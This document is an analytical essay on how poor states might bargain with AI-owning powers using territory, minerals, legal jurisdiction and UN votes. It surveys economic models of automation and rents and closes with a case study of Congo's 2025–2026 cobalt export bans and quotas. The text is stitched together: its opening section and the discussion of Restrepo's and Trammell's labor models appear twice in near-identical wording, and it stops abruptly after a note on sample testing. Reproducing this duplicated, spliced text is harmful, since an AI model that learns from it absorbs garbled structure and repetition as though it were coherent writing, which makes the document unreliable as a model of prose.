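# Land, resources, jurisdiction and votes as the bargaining assets of poor states in an automated economy

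## What poor states still own, and how leverage is measured

In an economy where machines do nearly all the work, a poor state's bargaining position rests on what it controls apart from its people's labor. Many poor countries entered world trade by selling cheap labor in garment factories, on plantations or in call centres. A government that loses that market, and owns little capital or computing power, still has territory, minerals, sites for power stations, airspace, coastal waters, claims to satellite orbits, the authority to make law and a vote in international organisations. These are its residual assets, meaning what a state still controls when its people's labor no longer earns anything. It bargains with the AI-owning powers, which are states or state-backed companies that control advanced AI and the computing capacity to run it. How much poor states can get from those powers, and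 for how long, depends partly on economics and partly on law and force.

### The premise about labor

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough compute (computing capacity), and that compute grows without limit. Suppose the compute needed to replace a worker could otherwise produce goods worth 30 a day. No employer will pay that worker more than 30 a day, because the machine would then be cheaper. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because using compute for the worker's job means giving up those other goods.

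In the simplest version of the model, where growth needs every kind of work, total output ends up as

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Labor's share of income is then H / (Q + H). H stays roughly where it is while Q grows, so the share tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that world compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, against 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain, which would make all of humanity a rounding error. The same figures suggest there is some way to go. Restrepo puts present capacity at about 10^21, and eight billion brains at the low estimate come to nearly 10^26, so on this yardstick people still outweigh machines tens of thousands of times over. (Brain operations may be a poor guide to the compute needed for a brain's paid work, and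 Restrepo gives no date.)

In the model, wages still stay positive, and total wages end up at least as high as before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so an efficient market can't pay them less than they would make there. Restrepo concedes that this argument fails if production also needs other finite resources, because those workers would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would expand the supply of land and energy. He adds in a footnote that even if it isn't, the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce factors would rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

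For a poor state, the footnote matters more than the main result. If wages do fall, the compensating income comes from land and resources and goes to whoever holds title to them. The model doesn't distinguish between countries, so it can't be used to identify the title holders.

Workers can also earn a wage without having bargaining power. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AI economy nobody would miss us. A country whose workers still earn some wages in that economy therefore gains nothing by threatening a strike.

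Some economists doubt that labor's share has to vanish at all. Philip Trammell sets out their best case, before rejecting it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Some goods are "human-intrinsic": part of the point of a concert is that people are playing. Trammell imagines consumers whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can deliver ten times the satisfaction that people can. But as machine goods pile up, one more of them adds almost nothing, and spending drifts towards whatever is still scarce. With L fixed at 1, the formula gives labor about 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

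Trammell thinks the share will probably fall towards zero anyway. Human services are not the only thing in limited supply, and natural resources come first on his list of the others: mining alone makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%. Enjoying a human performance takes time, which people could spend on something machines do better. And inventors keep finding new goods that pull spending away from old ones. The original Coca-Cola had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth now, though its maker could restrict supply as it pleased. (That last argument is bad news for owners of minerals as well as for singers.)

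I would not expect a surviving taste for human work to rescue most poor countries in any case.

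## What poor states still own, and how leverage is measured

In an economy where machines do nearly all the work, a poor state's bargaining position rests on what it controls apart from its people's labor. Many poor countries entered world trade by selling cheap labor in garment factories, on plantations or in call centres. A government that loses that market, and owns little capital or computing power, still has territory, minerals, sites for power stations, airspace, coastal waters, claims to satellite orbits, the authority to make law and a vote in international organisations. These are its residual assets, meaning what it still controls when its people's labor no longer earns anything. It bargains with the AI-owning powers, which are states, or companies backed by a state, that control advanced AI and the computing capacity to run it. How much poor states can get from those powers, and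 for how long, depends partly on economics and partly on law and force.

### The premise about labor

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing capacity, and that this capacity grows without limit. Suppose the computing capacity needed to replace a worker could otherwise produce goods worth 30 a day. No employer will pay that worker more than 30 a day, because above that the machine is cheaper. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because using computing capacity for the worker's job means giving up what it could produce elsewhere.

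In the simplest version of the model, where growth needs every kind of work, total output ends up as

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Labor's share of income is then H / (Q + H). H stays roughly where it is while Q grows, so the share tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that world compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, against 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain, which would make all of humanity a rounding error. The same figures suggest there is some way to go. Restrepo puts present capacity at about 10^21, and eight billion brains at the low estimate come to nearly 10^26, so on this yardstick people still outweigh machines tens of thousands of times over. (Brain operations may be a poor guide to the compute needed for a brain's paid work, and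 Restrepo gives no date.)

In Restrepo's model, wages stay positive, and total wages end up at least as high as before AI. Workers could always form a separate zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so an efficient market can't pay them less than that. Restrepo concedes that this argument fails if production also needs other finite resources, because the workers in the separate zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he adds in a footnote, the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce factors would still rise, and people own those factors just as they own their labor.

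The footnote matters more to a poor state than the main result, because if wages do fall, the compensation comes as income from land and resources and goes to whoever owns them. The model has no national borders, and Restrepo doesn't consider which countries those owners would live in.

Workers can also earn a wage without having any bargaining power. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AI economy nobody would miss us. A country whose workers are still paid in that economy gains nothing by threatening a strike.

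Some commentators doubt that labor's share has to vanish at all. The economist Philip Trammell sets out their case, before coming down against it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Some goods are "human-intrinsic": part of the point of a concert is that people are playing. Trammell imagines consumers whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can deliver up to ten times the satisfaction that people can. But as machine goods pile up, one more of them adds almost nothing, and spending drifts towards whatever is still scarce. With L fixed at 1, the formula gives labor about 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

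Trammell thinks the share will probably fall towards zero anyway. Other things besides human services are in limited supply, and he lists natural resources first. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. Enjoying a human performance also takes time, which people could spend on something machines do better. And new goods keep drawing spending away from old ones. The original Coca-Cola had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth now, even though its maker could restrict supply at will. This last argument implies that mineral owners, like human performers, could lose spending to new goods.

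A lasting preference for human work would probably not rescue most poor countries, because buyers of T-shirts and phone support don't much care who did the work. Tourism and music might be exceptions, but Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could keep up labor's share of GDP while the share going to ordinary wages shrinks to nothing.

The bargaining analysis from here on assumes that human work will not keep a large share of income. If it does, poor states will have more to trade than territory and votes.

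### The assets and the law behind them

Each residual asset has its own legal basis.

- Land, minerals and energy sites: under UN General Assembly Resolution 1803 (XVII), of December 1962, nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and set the conditions on which they authorise, restrict or prohibit development.
- Airspace: every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air above its territory under a 1944 convention. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, restated in December 2025 that states may designate routes and close areas to flight.
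- The sea: under the *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982), a coastal state has sovereign rights over fish, seabed resources and energy from wind and water out to 200 nautical miles.
- Orbits: nobody owns these. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, which an ITU (2023) resolution repeats, treats orbits and radio frequencies as limited natural resources to which countries may have "equitable access", with account taken of developing countries' needs.
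- Law-making: under Article 2 of the United Nations Charter all members are sovereign equals, and the UN may not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.
- Votes: under Article 18 of the Charter each member of the General Assembly has one vote, whatever its size.

Leverage is the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something, and the law limits what a state can withhold under several of these rights. A coastal state can't stop foreign ships from passing through its 200-mile zone or foreign companies from laying submarine cables there. If it lacks the boats to take the whole catch it allows, it must let other states have the surplus, though it may charge them. A government that nationalises a mine owes compensation under Resolution 1803. A UN member two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts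 that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

Resolution 1803 is also not binding in itself, but the International Court of Justice has since recognised its principle, permanent sovereignty over natural resources, as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they voted for it. The resolution grew out of a Chilean proposal of 1952 and passed by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' history of the text, *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*.

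Many of the governments that hold these rights could not defend them by force. They have recognised title, meaning that other states accept their ownership as lawful. In *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, Jackson and Rosberg (1982) asked how such states survive. They distinguished empirical statehood, meaning actual control over territory and people, from juridical statehood, meaning acceptance by other states. Much of sub-Saharan Africa did badly on the empirical test. They counted more than 41 successful coups in 22 countries between 1958 and mid-1981, and in 1981 the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda had no monopoly of force at home. Yet no African state had broken up, or lost territory to a neighbour, against the wishes of its government.

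The paper's clearest evidence is the contrast between Transkei and Lesotho. Transkei, a "homeland" set up by apartheid South Africa, functioned about as well as some neighbouring states, but it had none of the rights of a state because only South Africa recognised it. Lesotho, a recognised state surrounded by South Africa, had all of those rights. Jackson and Rosberg attribute the survival of weak African states to African nationalism, which adopted the colonial borders, to weak governments' fear that their own borders could be challenged, to the UN and similar bodies, and to outside powers' reluctance to intervene uninvited. In their account, a state's territory, including its offshore waters and airspace, is legally the "property" of its government.

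Under Article 77 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state's rights over its continental shelf do not depend on occupation. If the state leaves the minerals alone, nobody else may take them without its express consent. A government with no ships therefore has the same legal rights over its seabed as one with a navy.

A state can keep legal title to its land and resources even when it fails to defend them, but compensation comes slowly. Congo brought a case against Uganda in 1999 over the war on its territory. Ventura's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* reports that in February 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in five yearly instalments, partly for damage related to natural resources. The order came about 23 years after the case began, and few finance ministers could plan around money that takes so long to arrive.

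Recognition also protects governments, whose interests can differ from those of their people. Jackson and Rosberg cite Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), where by one estimate the ruling elite misappropriated as much as 60% of the national budget while outside support kept the regime in place. A state may therefore bargain well for its cobalt without its citizens receiving any of the money.

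### The bargaining test

An asset can earn money without giving its owner any leverage. A small copper producer selling at the world price may collect a good resource rent, which is income above the cost of making the asset available. But if it stopped selling, its customers would buy elsewhere and hardly notice. Finding out whether an owner can demand more requires three numbers.

Substitution cost is what it would cost the buyer to do without the asset by using another supplier, material, site or route. Coercion cost is what it would cost a stronger party to seize the asset or force its owner to grant access, including any fighting, sanctions, lost allies and sabotage. The lower of the two is the price ceiling, because above that price the buyer will switch or use force. The price floor is the rival bid, which is what a competing buyer would pay.

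Suppose a site for a large data centre saves the buyer 40 compared with the next-best site, forcing access would cost the buyer 25, and a rival bids 15. The price falls between 15, which the state could get from the rival, and 25, above which the buyer would do better to force access. An even split would put it at 20, but in practice it depends on which side loses less by waiting.

| Substitution cost | Coercion cost | Rival bid | Price |
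|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 15 | 15 to 25 |
| 60 | 25 | 15 | 15 to 25 |
| 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 to 20 |
| 40 | 50 | 15 | 15 to 40 |
| 40 | 25 | 24 | 24 to 25 |
| 40 | 25 | none | 0 to 25 |
| 40 | 5 | 15 | at most 5, unless the rival defends its bid |

Owners of valuable assets tend to overlook the case in the second row. The site's value has risen by half, but the owner can't charge more because force was already the cheaper option for the buyer. A higher coercion cost would help the owner, and recognised title raises that cost. The more trouble other states make over a seizure, the closer the price ceiling gets to the site's full value.

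In the last row, the buyer can take the site by coercion at a cost of 5, so it has no reason to match an offer of 15. The rival's offer protects the owner only if the rival will also defend the purchase, which raises the coercion cost. If instead the substitution cost drops to 10, below the rival's bid, the buyer turns to the substitute and the owner sells to the rival for at most 15.

A poor state's leverage is limited by how hard it would be for an AI-owning power to replace the state's asset or coerce the state into giving it up. The power can make replacement easier by researching other materials and sites, and coercion easier by building military or economic strength. The poor state can do less to make either harder.

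The owner must also be physically and politically able to withhold the asset, and to survive the lost income while it does. Jackson and Rosberg described African states in 1982 as highly dependent on a few primary exports for foreign exchange, with some spending over half of it on imported oil. A government in that position may settle near 15 for an asset worth 25 to the buyer, because it can't pay its soldiers through a long standoff.

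Owners of similar assets must also avoid undercutting each other. Suppose a neighbouring country has a site that would save the buyer 38, compared with 40 for the first site. If the neighbour will lease it for almost nothing, losing the first site costs the buyer only about 2, so the ceiling drops from 25 to about 2. The rival can lease the neighbour's site too, so the floor also falls. If both governments insist on 25, the ceiling returns to 25, but each could then win the whole contract by asking for 24.

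### How the bargain shifts after investment

These numbers change once a foreign company has built something. Before it invests, the company can choose among countries and gets generous terms. After it has spent money it can't recover, the host state gains bargaining power and raises taxes or rewrites the contract. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and it became known as the obsolescing bargain.

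Suppose a mine costs 100 to build in the host country and an equivalent one costs 140 abroad. Before construction, going elsewhere would cost the company an extra 40. Once it has spent the 100, leaving means paying the full 140 for a new mine, so its substitution cost rises from 40 to 140. The host can use this increase to demand more only if coercing it would cost more than 40. If coercion costs 25, the most the host can extract is 25, both before and after construction.

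Companies know this, so they invest in stages or invest less than they otherwise would. They also seek protection under investment treaties, which let them take a host government to arbitration. Poor states sign these treaties to attract capital, and once a few have signed, the rest may feel they have to, even if all of them would have been better off had none signed. A government that forces worse terms on one investor also risks deterring future ones.

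How much leverage shifts depends on how much of the investment cannot be moved. A dam's owner cannot relocate it, but a shipowner who dislikes a new fee can register the ship under another flag.

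## Whether land and minerals gain value when machines do the work

The bargaining examples so far took an asset's value to its buyer as given. Economists disagree about whether full automation would raise or lower that value, and one 2021 paper contains an argument for each answer.

### The case for landowners and the case against

David Ricardo argued in the early nineteenth century that landowners gain as a population grows, because farmers have to farm poorer soil and will pay more for the good soil. The American reformer Henry George applied the idea to technology in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He argued that because people need land to work, an invention that makes them more productive lets landowners charge more for access, and wages stay where they were. In another passage, reproduced on the website Wealth and Want, George asked what would happen if inventions removed the need for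 labor altogether. By his logic, landowners would then receive everything.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) give a modern version in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. In their model, machines can replace workers perfectly, but production also needs natural resources. Investors keep building machines until the return falls to the minimum that savers will accept. Wages also stop rising at that point, because no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to use a machine, as in Restrepo's model. Any further gain goes to the owners of natural resources, because the supply of those resources is fixed.

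Korinek and Stiglitz mention this only as an extreme case, and their main argument about resources points the other way. AI could help producers make the same goods with less fuel and ore, for example by running transport networks more efficiently. (They grant that data centres use a lot of energy, but still expected demand for energy and natural resources to fall on balance.)

In their model, a poor country exports a natural resource, and rich countries combine it with skilled labor. World output is

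Y = L^(1−r) × N^r

where L is skilled labor, N is the resource and r is the resource's share of world income, all of which goes to the exporter. Now suppose an invention lets skilled workers take over some tasks that used to need the resource, so that r falls from 0.2 to 0.1. With 100 units of skilled labor and 50 of the resource, world output rises from 87 to 93, while the exporter's income falls from 17.4 to 9.3. The exporter's terms of trade, meaning the price of its exports relative to its imports, have worsened by 46%.

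The invention also helps the exporter a little, because a richer world wants more of the resource for the tasks that still need it. Korinek and Stiglitz show that for a small change this benefit outweighs the loss only if

N/L < e^(−1/r)

When r is 0.2, the world would have to have fewer than 0.7 units of the resource for every 100 units of skilled labor. When r is 0.05, the threshold is about two units per billion. So in this model, almost any exporter of a resource that AI learns to do without becomes poorer. A country that also has skilled workers may still gain. With the figures above, a small change of this kind hurts a country only if its ratio of the resource to skilled labor is more than about 1.8 times the world average.

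The damage depends on a change in technology. If the world doubled its skilled labor (L) from 100 to 200 but kept its old methods, the exporter's income would rise from 17.4 to 30.3. Chile's nitrate exporters suffered from a change in technology after chemists learned to make nitrogen compounds from air. AI could bring both changes at once, by increasing the number of machines that need a mineral and by helping engineers design machines that don't need it.

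### How easily machines can replace a resource

The effect of having more machines can be worked out separately. Take an economy whose output comes from machines, K, and a resource in fixed supply, N:

Y = [(1 − a) K^ρ + a N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. The weight a measures the resource's importance in production. The elasticity σ measures how readily producers switch between the resource and machines. When the resource becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines, producers use about σ% more machines per unit of the resource.

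In a competitive market, a unit of the resource earns what one more unit would add to output, which is a × (Y/N)^(1−ρ). Multiplying that by N and dividing by Y gives the resource's share of income. Doing the same for machines and taking the ratio gives

resource share / machine share = [a / (1 − a)] × (K/N)^((1 − σ)/σ)

Suppose K keeps growing while N stays fixed. If σ is below one, the exponent is positive and the resource's share rises towards one, as George would have expected. If σ is above one, the exponent is negative and the share falls towards zero. If σ is exactly one, the share stays constant at *a*.

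To put numbers on this, set a at 0.05 and N at 1, and let K grow from 1 to 19. At the start, output is 1 and the resource earns 0.05, whatever the elasticity. After the 19-fold growth in machines:

| Elasticity σ | Total output | Resource's share | Resource's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 50% | 5.00 |
| 1 | 16.4 | 5% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 1.2% | 0.21 |

In the bottom row, the owner's share has dropped by three-quarters but its income has quadrupled. As long as technology stays the same, more machines always make a fixed resource more valuable in absolute terms, or at worst leave its value unchanged. An exporter in that row gets richer while falling far behind the owners of the machines. (An extra machine there always adds at least 0.9 to output, however many already exist, so investors may never have a reason to stop building.)

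With the same numbers, owners acting together could threaten far more harm than their rent suggests. If they all withheld the resource at once, output at an elasticity of 2 would fall from 17.6 to 17.1. That loss of about 0.42 is 2.4% of output and about twice the 0.21 that the market pays for the resource. At an elasticity of 1 or 0.5, output would fall to zero. The coercion cost would still cap what the owners could extract.

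### What the record suggests about substitution

For natural resources as a whole, the past half-century looks most like the middle row. In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2024) found that energy deposits, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture together earn less than 5% of world income. This share has shown no trend since 1970, even though world population has doubled, and they conclude that the share is unlikely to grow much.

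Their conclusion depends on the assumption that future populations will stay close to sizes the world has already seen, and a machine stock that multiplied thousands of times over would be far outside that range. The share could also have stayed flat because prospectors kept finding deposits and engineers kept finding ways to use less, even though resources are hard to replace. Fossil fuels account for a disproportionate part of the total, so it could hold steady while oil states lose and copper states gain.

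Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, accept that the income share of a fixed factor eventually rises to one if machines can't easily replace it. They doubt that the supply of any such factor will be a binding limit in the foreseeable future. People use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, and miners could extract them with enough energy.

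They choose an elasticity of one as a middle case. With land's share at 5%, output eventually grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, because part of every gain goes into building more machines. If technology improves by 1% a year, output and land rents both grow by 20% a year. Output would grow by 1.5% a year if capital earned a third of income and labor were still needed.

If energy use also grew by 20% a year, it would multiply 5,000-fold in about 47 years, so sunlight would meet demand for less time than the ratio suggests.

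Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume the same elasticity and get a much gloomier result. Their simulation gives minerals a 10% share of output and makes automation the only kind of technological progress. Because the supply of minerals is fixed, each new machine adds less output than the last, and investors eventually stop adding machines. Output and mineral income then stop growing. Wages peak after about ten years and end up no higher than the return on a machine. A country that exports both minerals and labor would gain a limited amount from its minerals and lose heavily on its labor.

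An elasticity of one fixes the resource's share by assumption, so neither model is evidence about whether the share will rise. The models differ on whether technology keeps improving, which determines whether rents keep growing or level off. Korinek and Suh also think it is hard to predict which scarce inputs will matter most. They expect the bottleneck at first to be chips and chip factories, and firms can build more of both. Rare minerals or energy might become the bottleneck only later, so a poor state's deposit may take longer to gain value.

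### Land that people enjoy directly

Minerals and power sites are inputs to production, but people also pay for some scarce things for their own sake, such as a house by the sea. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a fixed good of this kind, and a basic resource that people can either consume directly or turn into the automated good. The result is

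pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

The symbols are:

- p: the price, or rent, of one unit of the fixed good
- S: the total supply of the fixed good
- β: the weight people give the fixed good in their preferences
- γ: the weight they give to consuming the basic resource
- M: the total amount of the basic resource, which also serves as money
- q: the price of the automated good, which falls as automation improves
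- X: the quantity of the automated good that people buy

With the preferences Song assumes, people spend β/γ times as much on the fixed good as on direct consumption of the basic resource. Making automated goods uses up qX of the basic resource, which leaves M − qX to consume directly. Rent doesn't change this total because it only passes from some people to others. Since M, S, β and γ don't change, p can rise only if qX, total spending on automated goods, falls.

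Let M be 100, S be 10 and β equal γ. If people buy 60 automated goods at a price of 1, they spend 60, and the fixed good costs (100 − 60)/10 = 4. Suppose automation then cuts the price of the automated good to 0.1. If people buy 200, they spend only 20, and the price of the fixed good doubles to 8. If they buy 800, they spend 80, and the price of the fixed good halves to 2. Cheaper automated goods can therefore raise or lower land prices. In this example, the price of the fixed good cannot exceed 10, which it approaches as spending on automated goods falls toward zero.

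Whether rent rises depends on how quickly people tire of automated goods. When all consumers are alike, Song shows that rent rises if doubling their consumption of automated goods cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, and falls if the cut is smaller. In one simulation, productivity rises from 0.1 to 10,000 and the fixed good's price again can't exceed 10. The price rises by 7.1 when people tire quickly and falls by 3.7 when they tire slowly.

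This model is stylised, and a poor state should be careful about which of its assets it applies the model to. People in the model consume the fixed good directly and don't use it to make anything, which describes a stretch of coast better than a cobalt deposit. If automated goods contain cobalt, higher spending on them could raise its price, the opposite of Song's result. The model's basic resource also never grows, whereas in the growth models above, the expanding stock of machines drives rents up. Song also notes that higher rents might lead people to create more of the supposedly fixed good.

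Song treats computing capacity as a separate scarce input, and minerals may behave in a similar way. In Song's simulation, when demand for the final good is fixed and better technology gets more out of each unit of capacity, the rent on capacity falls from 64 to 0.000004, even though the supply of capacity has not grown. When capacity instead sets a hard limit on output and people want more than that limit allows, the rent rises from 446 to 607. The rent on a mineral would likewise fall if engineers could keep reducing the amount each machine needs, and it could rise if every machine needed a fixed amount.

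Song adds that controlling an asset may bring political influence, or the power to exclude others, even when the asset earns no rent, and that a model of competitive markets leaves this out. Under the bargaining test, this power counts as leverage.

### Which countries would collect

For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), attribute this to underused labor, which a poor country could make more productive by importing equipment and know-how. Once machines can do the work, that source of growth disappears. Incomes per person then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person each country started with.

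They think countries rich in the natural resources that an automated economy needs most may be an exception. Their example is the Gulf, where American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and neighbouring states because of the oil, not the quantity or quality of local labor. But they think the exception is small. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, their share of world income probably wouldn't pass 5% for a long time, if ever. Foreigners also own much of the developing world's resource wealth, including about half of South Africa's.

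The Gulf is not a close guide for most poor states because its rulers can put oil money into AI companies, so they could still earn a return on capital if oil lost its value. Trammell and Patel observe that the sultan of Oman can buy into xAI, which an ordinary American saver can't do directly. A government without savings depends on the resource alone, and may not have even that if an earlier government sold the mine outright. A sale price is rent turned into a lump sum, as George pointed out in *Progress and Poverty*, and the seller can claim later increases only through tax or renegotiation. Some of the rent on a mineral may also go to the few countries that refine it.

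Trammell and Patel do expect natural resources' share of income to reach 100% eventually, once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they think it may stay low for a long time before that. The 5% also excludes urban land, which is valuable because other people are nearby. Many poor countries have large cities, and land there could lose much of its value if the residents lost their wages.

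Automation could also make it easier for investors to avoid any particular country. Robot factories don't need a trained workforce, so they can go almost anywhere until natural resources run short, and Trammell and Patel suggest that some could end up in international waters or in space. Suppose an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries sends all new investment to whichever has the lower tax. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital as the other after about a decade, and at a return of 100%, after a year. Trammell and Patel also cite an estimate that GPUs, the chips used for AI, lose 30% of their value annually. If a government raises taxes on a finished data centre, the owner may therefore stay only until the chips need replacing, which weakens the obsolescing bargain.

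A country that earns resource rent may also pay rent to whoever owns the AI it uses. George's argument assumes that land is the only thing nobody can reproduce, but a leading AI model may be hard to reproduce too. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like the United Kingdom whose AI belongs to a foreign company. The company charges well above the cost of running the AI, and the licence fees it takes out of the country are worth about 13% of national output every year. Customers that are companies can deduct these fees from their taxable profit, so corporate tax collects little of the money. The foreign owner uses it to buy local companies and ends up with about 70% of the country's capital.

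| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Foreign-owned share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on the AI rent | 0 | 69% |
| Four-fifths of computing located abroad, no tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

These results are the same in the long run whether the computing takes place at home or abroad. That is discouraging for governments that hope to profit from AI by hosting data centres, because the lasting profit comes from the model and goes to its owner. At the world average share, natural resources would bring in less than 5% of output, which would not cover licence fees of 13%, although a major oil exporter could cover them.

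Wossnig assumes that the AI rent is a quarter of the value that AI and cognitive workers produce together. Competition between AI suppliers could shrink the rent, but it could reach a quarter of national output or more if it grew as automation spread. The 70% figure is high partly because the basic model has no trade in goods, so the foreign owner can spend its earnings only on local assets. A poor country with little office work might also buy less AI than the United Kingdom and pay out a smaller share.

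The policies that work best in Wossnig's simulation require only the authority to tax revenue earned inside the country or payments leaving it, not minerals or land. That authority is also a residual asset, though governments may already have bargained part of it away. Tax treaties commonly cap the tax on outgoing royalties at rates from the low single digits to the mid-teens, well below the 30% in the last row.

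## Congo's cobalt export bans and quotas, 2025–2026

The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines nearly three-quarters of the world's cobalt, so its government can create a world shortage on its own, which most mineral exporters could do only as a group. In February 2025 it banned cobalt exports, and eight months later it replaced the ban with strict quotas. The price more than quadrupled, then fell by almost half, and on 30 November 2026 Congo stopped exports again.

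Cobalt is used in rechargeable batteries and heat-resistant alloys for jet engines. Congo sells most of its cobalt as cobalt hydroxide, an intermediate product that is 20–40% cobalt. China does nearly 80% of the world's cobalt refining. Tonnages and prices in this trade normally refer to the cobalt content alone.

### From the price collapse to the second ban

Cobalt prices fell from mid-2022 onwards. By mid-February 2025, cobalt hydroxide delivered to China sold for $5.60 a pound (about $12,300 a tonne), which the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026) puts at or below cost. Congo's government taxes cobalt exports according to their market price, so its revenue from them fell. On 22 February it banned all cobalt exports for four months, and in June it extended the ban by three months.

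The price of cobalt hydroxide doubled to about $25,000 a tonne within weeks of the ban, although Chinese refiners still had plenty of stock. Congolese cobalt takes months to reach China, and cargoes that had left before the ban kept arriving into May. The first price jump therefore came from fear of a shortage.

In September 2025 Congo's regulator, ARECOMS, announced that quotas would replace the export ban from 16 October. Companies could export 18,125 tonnes of cobalt in the rest of 2025 and 96,600 tonnes in each of the next two years. S&P Global's *Congo's export quotas squeeze cobalt supply as Indonesia's ramps up* (2025) puts the annual quota at 48% of Congo's 2024 production. But ARECOMS's testing procedures were not ready, and the Cobalt Institute reports that no cobalt left the country until 2026. *DR Congo resumes cobalt exports after 10-month halt*, a news agency report in The Guardian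 Nigeria, dates the restart slightly earlier. The shortage got worse even though the ban had formally ended, and cobalt hydroxide finished the year at $55,700 a tonne.

The hydroxide price peaked in April 2026, according to market data in MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). Refined cobalt started falling earlier, declining slowly through the first half of the year after a spike in January, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Expectations vs Fundamentals* (2026). From June, prices fell across the cobalt market. ПРАЙМ's *Мировые цены на кобальт упали на 24% в сентябре* (2026) reports that world cobalt prices dropped 24% in September, to $42,300 a tonne.

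The cobalt price fell from $58,000 early in the year to about $33,500 by late November, according to *La RDC suspend ses exportations de cobalt* (2026), a radio report on allAfrica. (The report gives the fall as 30%, but its figures imply 42%.) The November price was roughly what hydroxide had fetched when Congo announced the quotas 14 months earlier. ARECOMS blamed slowing consumption, rising inventories and speculation. It suspended exports until further notice and said it would review the decision after four months.

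### How ARECOMS allocates quotas and collects the royalty

Congo set up ARECOMS in 2019 to bring artisanal miners, who mostly dig by hand, into the legal economy (S&P Global, 2025). The agency now decides who may export cobalt and how much. Each year it divides a base quota of 87,000 tonnes among mining companies and keeps a further 9,600 tonnes as a strategic quota to hand out at its discretion.

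To qualify for the base quota, a company must have exported at least 100 tonnes in 2024 and must still have cobalt in the ground. A company that owns a refinery but hasn't run its own mine in the past five years gets no quota. ARECOMS bases most shares on average production over the previous three years. A state company with exclusive rights to buy artisanal cobalt has a separate allowance of 470 tonnes a month.

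The three-year average favours old mines over new ones, so most of the cut fell on the Chinese company CMOC, the world's largest cobalt miner, whose expansion had contributed most to the oversupply. CMOC opened its huge Kisanfu mine only in 2023. Its 2026 quota is 31,200 tonnes, or 27% of its 2025 output in Congo, according to Semafor's *DR Congo's cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause* (2026). The Swiss company Glencore has 22,800 tonnes, or 68% of its 2025 output.

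Before a company may ship anything, it must pay ARECOMS a 10% royalty on its maximum quota, at the market price on the day of payment. Suppose a company has a quota of 1,000 tonnes and the price is $50,000. It pays $5 million in advance. If the price drops to $33,500 before the cobalt is sold, and ARECOMS doesn't adjust the bill, the payment comes to 15% of the company's sales. The miner carries the risk of a falling price, and the state has its money even if the cobalt never leaves. (Financial Afrik's *DRC new conditions for cobalt exporters* (2025) describes a gentler rule, under which the royalty is due within 48 hours of shipment.)

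Exporters must also send a sample of each consignment for possible testing. In February 2026 ARECOMS found discrepancies in the results and temporarily halted exports from Lualaba, the province that ships about nine-tenths of Congo's hydroxide.

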